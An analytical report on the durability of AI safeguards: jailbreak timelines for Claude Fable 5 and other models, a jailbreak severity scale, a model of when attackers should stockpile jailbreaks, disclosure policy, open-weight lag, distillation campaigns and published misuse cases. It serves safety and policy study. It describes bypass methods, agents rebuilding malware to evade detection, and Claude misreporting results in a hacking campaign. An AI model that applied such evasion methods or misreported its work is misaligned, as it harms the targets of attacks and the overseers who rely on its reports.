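According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations when the government partly relented on 26 June. The Commerce Department never explained the controls before lifting them, Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse than Amazon's report or judged the same evidence by a stricter standard. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new launches would stop.

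### What the fix changed

The new classifier lowered b for one technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that the filter only detects the request and sends it to an older model. The 99% figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it, not to variations. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once, though Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

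Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". The new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than its predecessor.

In a survival estimate, the version that came back on 1 July counts as a new entry, timed from that date. Timing for its biology safeguards ends on 7 August, when Anthropic loosened them. Anthropic also loosened its restrictions on the behaviour at the centre of the June dispute. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, says that the model will look for vulnerabilities in source code for all users. Much of what counted as a breach in June was therefore permitted less than three months later, so a record that defined failure as "the model did something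 its developer meant to block" would have to change its definition partway through.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters score a jailbreak on four axes.

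| Axis | Question | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | The model does most of the work |
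| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

The scores add up to a provisional level. Raters may then raise it, for example if no fix is expected or if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Amazon's technique would get that rating if Anthropic's account of it is correct.

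Two of the scale's axes, capability gain and breadth, correspond roughly to g. The other two correspond roughly to how quickly b would rise for people other than the person who found the jailbreak. The scale is therefore a closer measure of added risk than a count of jailbreaks.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe because the capability gain was large. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

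These ratings follow the same logic as marginal risk and share its weakness, which is that they depend on what other tools are already available. Once several developers' models can find a certain class of flaw, a jailbreak that unlocks this ability in any one of them may rate close to zero. A falling average rating could therefore mean that safeguards are improving or that other developers' safeguards are poor. To compare ratings from different months, a reader needs to know which tools the raters counted as already available.

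A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on discoverability. That makes sense for estimating how many people will soon have it, but the score does not reflect the risk from a capable group that has already found it and kept it secret.

### Dates from other launches

Few other launches in 2025 and 2026 have usable dates. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Pliny announced a jailbreak on the first day, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). After Fable 5's return, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) relayed a security researcher's claim to have broken the new version, but described the claim as an online rumour.

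| Launch | Event | Time after launch |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Public claim | First day |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Disputed public claim | Under 2 days |
| Claude Fable 5 with new classifier, 1 July 2026 | Unconfirmed public claim | About 2 days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks for hacking, found by AISI | Before launch |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | No critical-severity jailbreak found | Censored on release day |

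In all three cases where someone publicly claimed to have bypassed a model's safeguards, the first claim came within about two days of launch. These cases include both gpt-oss, which anyone can download and alter, and Fable 5, which had some of the strongest safeguards on any hosted model, so the speed of the first claim is apparently very weak evidence of how strong the safeguards are. An outsider who expects a claim within the first week for every prominent model should barely change their estimate of b when one arrives.

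A universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 was found before launch, whereas in a censored observation none has been found by the time observation ends. The date of the next universal jailbreak is missing, and users of the released version need it to know how long the safeguards lasted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the company keeps running automated attacks after launch, and reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks. A dated list of those jailbreaks would be more useful than the description of the process.

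The closest thing to a measurement of decay comes from 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests its whole collection on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because the shutdown interrupted the test.

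If every jailbreak that worked on a newer model had also worked on the one before, then 70% of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 still worked on Opus 4.8, and 12% of those that worked on Opus 4.8 still worked on Fable 5. The half-life, or the time in which half of the jailbreaks stop working, would be 1.9 model releases at the first rate and a third of a release at the second.

These two half-lives differ by a factor of six, so no constant rate fits even this short series. Fable 5's new and much stricter classifiers probably explain most of the drop. The collection of jailbreaks may also have grown between tests, and Hall does not say how severe they were. If many only get past conversational refusals, Anthropic would not count those as breaches. The numbers also measure how techniques carry over from one model to the next, not how long one model's safeguards last.

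Some jailbreak techniques last much longer. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a universal jailbreak that works on models from several companies. The researcher began telling developers about it in September 2025 and describes the problem as still unsolved. The researcher has withheld the prompt, which is responsible but makes the claim hard for outsiders to check.

The public evidence does not support a usable estimate of how quickly safeguards decay after launch. It suggests that someone will almost certainly claim a jailbreak publicly within days. In one case, where the US government had taken the model off the market, a fix came within three weeks. For the time from launch to a first universal jailbreak, the public record provides only minimum values, and some data are missing.

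### Attackers who wait

All of these dates come from people who chose to reveal what they had found. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, argues that this makes safeguards look stronger than they are. Using a jailbreak risks the developer finding and blocking it, so an attacker with a good one may save it for a more capable model.

The essay turns this into a small model. Let D be the number of months the attacker waits, h the half-life of the jailbreak in months, and τ the time in which model capabilities double. The chance that the jailbreak still works after D months is 2^(−D/h). The essay assumes that each doubling of capability adds one more unit of value, so that a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting, relative to using the jailbreak at once, is then

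U(D) = 2^(−D/h) × (1 + D/τ)

In proportional terms, each extra month of waiting adds 1/(τ + D) through better models and takes away (ln 2)/h through decay. The gain shrinks as the wait gets longer while the loss stays the same, so waiting pays until the two are equal, at

D = h/ln 2 − τ

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The essay takes τ from METR's time horizons, which double about every 4.3 months.

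| Half-life h | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Practically none | About 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If the jailbreak has a half-life of a year, the attacker should wait 13 months, even though it will more likely than not have stopped working by then. If the half-life is below about three months, the attacker is never better off waiting.

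The wait depends almost entirely on the half-life h, which nobody has measured for secret jailbreaks, and hardly at all on the doubling time τ. Using AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks only changes the wait from 13 months to 12.6. The essay mentions an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that unknown flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses them. A half-life of five years would mean a wait of nearly seven years.

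Jailbreaks of hosted models probably don't last that long, because the developer can inspect requests and change its classifiers without waiting for customers to install anything. If we assume for illustration that releases came two months apart, 0DIN's counts would imply two half-lives, one of about four months and one of about three weeks. The best delay would be just over a month for the first and zero for the second. But those jailbreaks were already in a company's collection, and a jailbreak that a single group keeps to itself should last longer.

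The assumption about value also matters. If a jailbreak's value doubled with each doubling of capability, instead of growing by a fixed amount, there would be no best time to wait for. An attacker would gain by waiting indefinitely if h were longer than τ, and should act at once if it were shorter. Someone who writes phishing emails, by contrast, may gain almost nothing from a better model and so have no reason to wait. The essay acknowledges that the assumption could be wrong in either direction.

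Attackers also have reasons to act quickly that the formula leaves out. They may need money now, get arrested or lose the people who know how to use the jailbreak. Suppose an attacker's chance of still being in a position to use it also halves every 12 months. Combining this with the jailbreak's own 12-month half-life gives an effective half-life of six months and cuts the best delay from 13 months to 4.4. If rival groups hold the same jailbreak, each also risks another group using it first.

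Attackers also may not have to choose between using a jailbreak now and saving it for later. An attacker who can use one without the developer noticing can do so today and again next year. Saving it makes sense only where using it is likely to lead to a fix, so the argument does not apply to developers that ignore reports. It applies best to those with the most careful monitoring. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks after the fact.

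The essay gives no observed case of anyone stockpiling AI jailbreaks. Its author draws an analogy with software exploits and thinks it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups do. That seems plausible for state agencies and much less so for fraudsters. The essay also suggests that some skilled groups may not bother with jailbreaks until models become useful enough to them. In either case, b could jump when a much more capable model comes out, even if its safeguards are as good as the previous model's. The previous model's record of few incidents is therefore an unreliable guide when a stronger model is released.

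### Bounty programmes and the dispute over disclosure

Companies that receive jailbreak reports have much better data than the public, including the date of each report, a severity rating and the date of the fix, but very little of it becomes public. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) attributes this to missing reporting channels, strict confidentiality agreements and the developers' practice of grading reports themselves. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

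By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Both run bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, but researchers must first be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones". Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

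These agreements keep the jailbreaks that survival estimates depend on out of the public record. If a participant finds a universal jailbreak in a model's first week and the developer fixes it in the second, outsiders may still believe that nobody has found one. The public record then overstates the time to the first universal jailbreak by an unknown amount.

Developers have a good reason for secrecy, because anyone can use a jailbreak that becomes public before it is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and propose that agreements continue to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. Software security has long worked roughly this way, with embargoes of a few months.

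Google objects that jailbreaks are not like ordinary bugs, since fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. Fable 5 supports their view, as Anthropic had a classifier for Amazon's technique within 18 days of the directive. The cross-company jailbreak that a researcher has been reporting since September 2025 may support Google's view, unless the developers did not try very hard to fix it.

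Severity ratings are another source of conflict, because a developer that boasts of strong safeguards has a motive to rate a jailbreak as minor, while a researcher whose reward depends on severity has a motive to rate it as serious. The CJS scale would make these disagreements easier to see if other developers adopted it and published their scores. Legal scholars have also warned that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives a company some reason not to acknowledge a report.

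After the June episode, Anthropic opened a more permissive programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report the same technique to other companies. The programme pays nothing, although Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel may sell to criminals. Under the attacker-timing model with a half-life of 12 months, a bounty might have to exceed nearly twice what the jailbreak is worth to its holder today. It could be much lower for the many researchers who would never sell and mainly want credit and a reply.

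In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade jailbreaks by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once, and publish the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's existing process, but developers are free to ignore the reports. Regular statistics from a clearinghouse would let outsiders estimate how quickly developers fix the jailbreaks they hear about, but would not include those that attackers keep to themselves.

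## Open-weight and copied models as a limit on safeguards

Suppose a developer's safeguards would hold for five years, but another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model after six months. From then on, an attacker can simply download the second model. A safeguard protects a capability only until someone breaks it or until an unprotected model offers the same capability, whichever comes first:

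protected time = min(B, L)

Here B is the time until someone permanently breaks the safeguards, and L is the time until an unprotected model catches up. Jailbreak dates are evidence about B. Estimating L requires knowing how far open-weight models trail closed ones and how easily other developers can copy a closed model.

A developer can often fix a jailbreak of a hosted model, but cannot recall or patch downloaded copies of an open one. Once an open model matches a closed model's capabilities, P0 rises because attackers can get the same help whatever the closed model's developer does. This lowers the closed model's marginal risk without lowering the total risk.

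### Why safeguards on downloaded models are weak

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on a machine the developer cannot monitor and leave out any filter that is separate from the model.

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes them as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. A little further training can remove them, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Zhang notes that further training can also add harmful capabilities.

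Open-weight models often have few safeguards to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Open models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimates that a long attempt to attack one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, and it did not get as far into the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not the best of its time.

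### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing material about it from the training data. If this works, an attacker can't get the skill just by removing the model's refusals.

AISI assessed this approach on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biology tools, and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Someone who has the missing material and knows how to train a model may be able to restore the skill. This is probably still harder than removing refusals, because the attacker has to find specialised data rather than just examples of a model complying.

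Filtering may work less well for hacking, because hacking draws on the same knowledge of software that makes a model useful to programmers. Filtering also does little to extend L unless every developer of a leading open model does it, because attackers can choose any model that has the skill.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual measure of the lag compares dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the formula

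lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the date when a closed model first scored at least as high. On one general index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The lag of 3.4 months is the age of the performance that GLM-5.2 matched. It does not mean that an open model would match Fable 5 in another 3.4 months.

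In December 2025, AISI used outside data to estimate the general lag at four to eight months. There are several newer estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro across several kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for general capability and for hacking.

| Published | Source | What it measured | Lag |
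|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AISI | General capability | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General capability of DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI measured a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't show that it has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

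The measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. On AISI's short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like a closed model released five months earlier. On AISI's simulated network, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. CAISI estimated its overall lag at eight months. GLM-5.2 also lagged further on the network than on the short tasks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it struggles with long plans. Still, a real attack resembles the network more than the short tasks, so the shortest published lag probably understates how far open-weight models trail closed ones in carrying out real attacks.

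Developers may also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and most likely six, and suspected that it did better on benchmarks than in practice. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the gap was closer to weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Kimi K3 beat the best American models on some benchmarks, including one for designing web pages, but those results are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

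Open models don't always lag further behind closed ones in dangerous skills than in general ones. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so the lag for that skill was already close to zero.

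### The Kimi K3 assessment

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about a leading open model's hacking ability. The two governments' institutes first published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model as a hosted service. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

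One test was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The model must turn a known flaw into a working attack, and it gets partial credit for intermediate stages. The other test was "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to finish in April. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of work.

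| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network.

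In these results, the lag between open and closed models depends on the milestone. Kimi K3 trailed Mythos Preview by about three months in completing the network attack at least once. On the average number of steps, Kimi K3's 17 is close to the 16 that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. The lag for full control on ExploitBench cannot be measured yet, because closed models could achieve it but neither of these open models could. Only later releases can show how long that gap lasts.

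None of the figures is precise. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate between about 0.3% and 45%. The institutes based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and they give it a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. An outsider can reasonably conclude that an unprotected model can now sometimes carry out a simple network attack but is much less capable than the best closed models.

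### Copying a model by training on its answers

Developers of open models can shorten the lag by distillation, in which a company sends many requests to a stronger "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on a large scale and without permission from the teacher model's developer.

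In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns. The daily averages below are its totals divided by the length of each period.

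| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, which makes the GLM models | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

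According to Anthropic, operators linked to Alibaba collected Claude's written reasoning on programming and other long tasks and used it to help train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model. In a June letter reported by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic had counted only 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Either the campaign sped up sharply afterwards, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

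The number of exchanges measures the effort to copy Claude, but not how much the student model learned. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in programming and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. The research also found that distillation can give a student dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the exchanges include little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. If so, a developer cannot prevent this kind of copying just by blocking dangerous questions.

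Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to a distilled model. In February it said only that such models were "unlikely to retain" them. The stronger wording is correct for classifiers, monitoring and account bans, because these are not part of the answers a distilled model is trained on. A distilled model could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but the company training it decides whether to include any. The government tests of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 support the claim that these models have weak safeguards, but they don't show that distillation is the reason, since a developer could also release a model with weak safeguards without copying anyone.

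#### What the companies and the Chinese government say

The companies have said little publicly. Freifeld reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek had not replied to a request sent outside office hours (林, 2026, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*).

The Chinese government had already rejected similar accusations from Washington. Days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. The ministry argued that distillation is a common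 and neutral technique, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) notes that the foreign ministry had not answered the specific allegations, and that none of the companies was publicly known to have done so.

Anthropic's figures are detailed, but outsiders cannot check them, and the company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. The US agencies' advisory adds some support, though it may rest partly on the same companies' data.

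Claims about particular models are harder to assess. In July, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The public had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stages of training, though older Claude models had been available for much longer.

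#### How distillation affects the lag

Safeguards can slow copying as well as direct misuse. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect Fable 5's answers to hacking problems, gave up because the classifiers got in the way, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking. This could be because a student model learns little about subjects on which its teacher refuses to answer. B and L are therefore not independent, because a safeguard that is hard to break may also delay the open model that will eventually make it irrelevant. Zhipu's switch also shows that the delay depends on the weakest safeguards among the leading developers.

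Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and showing those customers Claude's answers. Moonshot allegedly passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This could distort estimates of the lag, because a person testing the hosted Kimi service might sometimes have been testing Claude. Running the downloaded weights avoids the problem. The institutes first published their Kimi K3 results before the weights were available, so repeating the tests on the downloaded model would be useful.

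### The adaptation buffer

Suppose a developer releases a closed model on 5 December 2026 and open-weight models lag six months behind. On 5 June 2027, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. These six months are the adaptation buffer, in which defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. AISI calls this "preparation time".

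Defenders cannot spend the whole lag before a comparable open model arrives on repairs, because they first have to learn what the new model can do. Suppose the new model is released on 5 December, and defenders need a month to learn what it can do and another four months to repair their systems. They would finish on 5 May, a month before the open model arrives if the lag is six months, but a month after it arrives if the lag is four months. A hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years would be late in either case.

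A jailbreak can end the protection earlier. If lasting breaks occur at a constant rate, with an average of m months until the first, the average protected time is

m × (1 − e^(−L/m))

| Average time to a lasting break | Average protected time with a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.6 months |
| 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 12 months | 4.7 months |
| 60 months | 5.7 months |

With a six-month lag, increasing the time to a break from 12 months to 60 adds only one month to the average protected time. Keeping the time to a break at 12 months and increasing the lag to nine months adds 1.6 months. Once safeguards are fairly strong, a developer may gain more by making the model harder to copy than by making it harder to jailbreak. Limiting access is one way to make copying harder. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public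 cannot use. Giving defenders such a model first also starts the buffer before the public release.

The six-month lag is a guess about the future, based on how long open models took to match earlier closed ones. AISI warns that its July results do not show whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Open models might take longer to match that jump, or distillation might let them catch up faster.

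Defenders keep some advantage after the buffer ends, because closed models keep improving. If the length of hacking task that the best models can complete continues to double every 4.7 months, it will be about 2.4 times as long by June 2027. Defenders with access to the newest closed models would then have better tools than attackers who rely on open ones. Open models can help defenders too. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used open models in July to fend off a hacking attempt by OpenAI models.

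### Download counts and modified versions

Once a model's weights are public, outsiders can see how often people download them from sites like Hugging Face and which modified versions they publish. Neither directly measures how people use the model, though it is tempting to treat them as if they did.

A download count measures file transfers, not people. An automated system might download the same model a thousand times, while a company that downloads it once might offer it to a million customers. The count also excludes private copies and downloads from other sites. A high count shows that a model is widely available, and a sudden rise suggests growing interest, but the count is almost useless for estimating A because it doesn't show what share of users are malicious. Developers also cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers.

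Published modified versions are better evidence, but they are evidence about b. If someone posts a working copy without refusals two days after release, an unskilled actor no longer needs to know how to remove them, and b is close to 1 from that date. A tester would still have to check that the copy complies with harmful requests and remains as capable as the original, because careless retraining can damage a model. The absence of such a copy is only weak evidence that the safeguards have held, since people who remove them to commit a crime have no reason to publish the result.

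## Misuse reports published by AI companies

A company that hosts its own model can see how people use it, and several companies now publish some of the misuse they find. Their reports are the most direct public evidence about A, the number of serious attempts. But they cover only attempts that a company noticed, understood and chose to describe, so they provide a minimum for A and little indication of how much higher the true number is.

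### How a case reaches a published report

Most cases start when a classifier or another automated system flags an account's requests as suspicious. Investigators then review the account's activity, look for linked accounts and try to work out who is behind them. The company bans the accounts, often passes information to governments or other companies, and later picks some cases to publish.

Misuse can drop out at every step. The examples here come from the September 2026 misuse report by Anthropic.

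| Step | What drops out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Misuse of other companies' models and of downloaded ones | A platform for biologists sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model |
| Stored data | Activity on channels where the company keeps no records | The same platform reached Claude through a service that retains no data |
| Automated flag | Requests that look harmless one at a time | A studio's fake dating personas sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, and no single exchange revealed the deception |
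| Investigation | Accounts whose owner or purpose stays unclear | Hackers used stolen access keys, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' real owners |
| Ban | Attempts that continue under a new account | The operator of the biology platform was back within days |
| Publication | Ordinary cases, and cases the company keeps private | Anthropic chose its "most notable and novel" cases |

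Published reports miss different types of misuse for different reasons. Fraud goes unreported mostly because automated systems fail to flag a scammer's flirtatious message, which looks like anyone else's, and because routine scams are not novel enough to publish. Hacking leaves clearer traces, but hackers can hide their identity by using stolen keys. Expert biology questions are hard to flag because the same question can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Influence campaigns can escape notice when each post reads like ordinary political writing. Anthropic found one Russian propaganda operation, in the Central African Republic, only after outside investigators tipped it off.

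The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many people used them. Two linked Iranian surveillance units ran 16 Claude accounts between them, while a single reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

### The 2025 espionage campaign and the cases that followed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign to which later cases have been compared. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

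The September 2026 report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cases include suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and lone activists. A cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this did not stop the system's use because it was already in place and runs on local models.

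The main espionage case involves a group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a focus on governments and drone makers. Anthropic says the group's activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if they did, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operator mainly stepped in to adjust the automated workflows. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

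The extortion case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. In another break-in, starting with one stolen developer credential, they gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole a victim's AI access key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

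Anthropic concludes that the way of working it documented in 2025 has spread to every class of actor it investigated. The cases are evidence of who can now run such operations, but they can't show how common the operations are, because Anthropic chose unusual cases.

Some cases include numbers that look like estimates of P1, the chance of success with the model. A lone activist who attacked European political organisations got inside at least 14 (33%) of the 42 he tracked. But Anthropic might not have published the case if he had got into none. Internal access is also only part of a harmful outcome, and nobody knows how many of the 42 he would have breached without Claude. Anthropic's reports use "uplift" to mean its investigators' judgement of how much AI added to an operation's speed, scale and depth. This judgement is made without a comparison group, so it is not the same quantity as the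 uplift measured in trials.

### Biological work that passed the classifiers by design

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons development. It describes five cases, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. If misuse means deliberate use to cause harm, some or all of these cases may not count. They are better evidence that people doing sensitive research are willing to evade access rules to use American models.

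| Case | Claude's help | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible | Editing of research documents, after Claude had refused the original grant application | Blocked the grant application |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Data analysis, study design and editing, mostly clerical in Anthropic's view | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
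| How a group of viruses related to smallpox evades the immune system | A complete grant application, drafted by Claude Opus 5 in about an hour | Did not block it |
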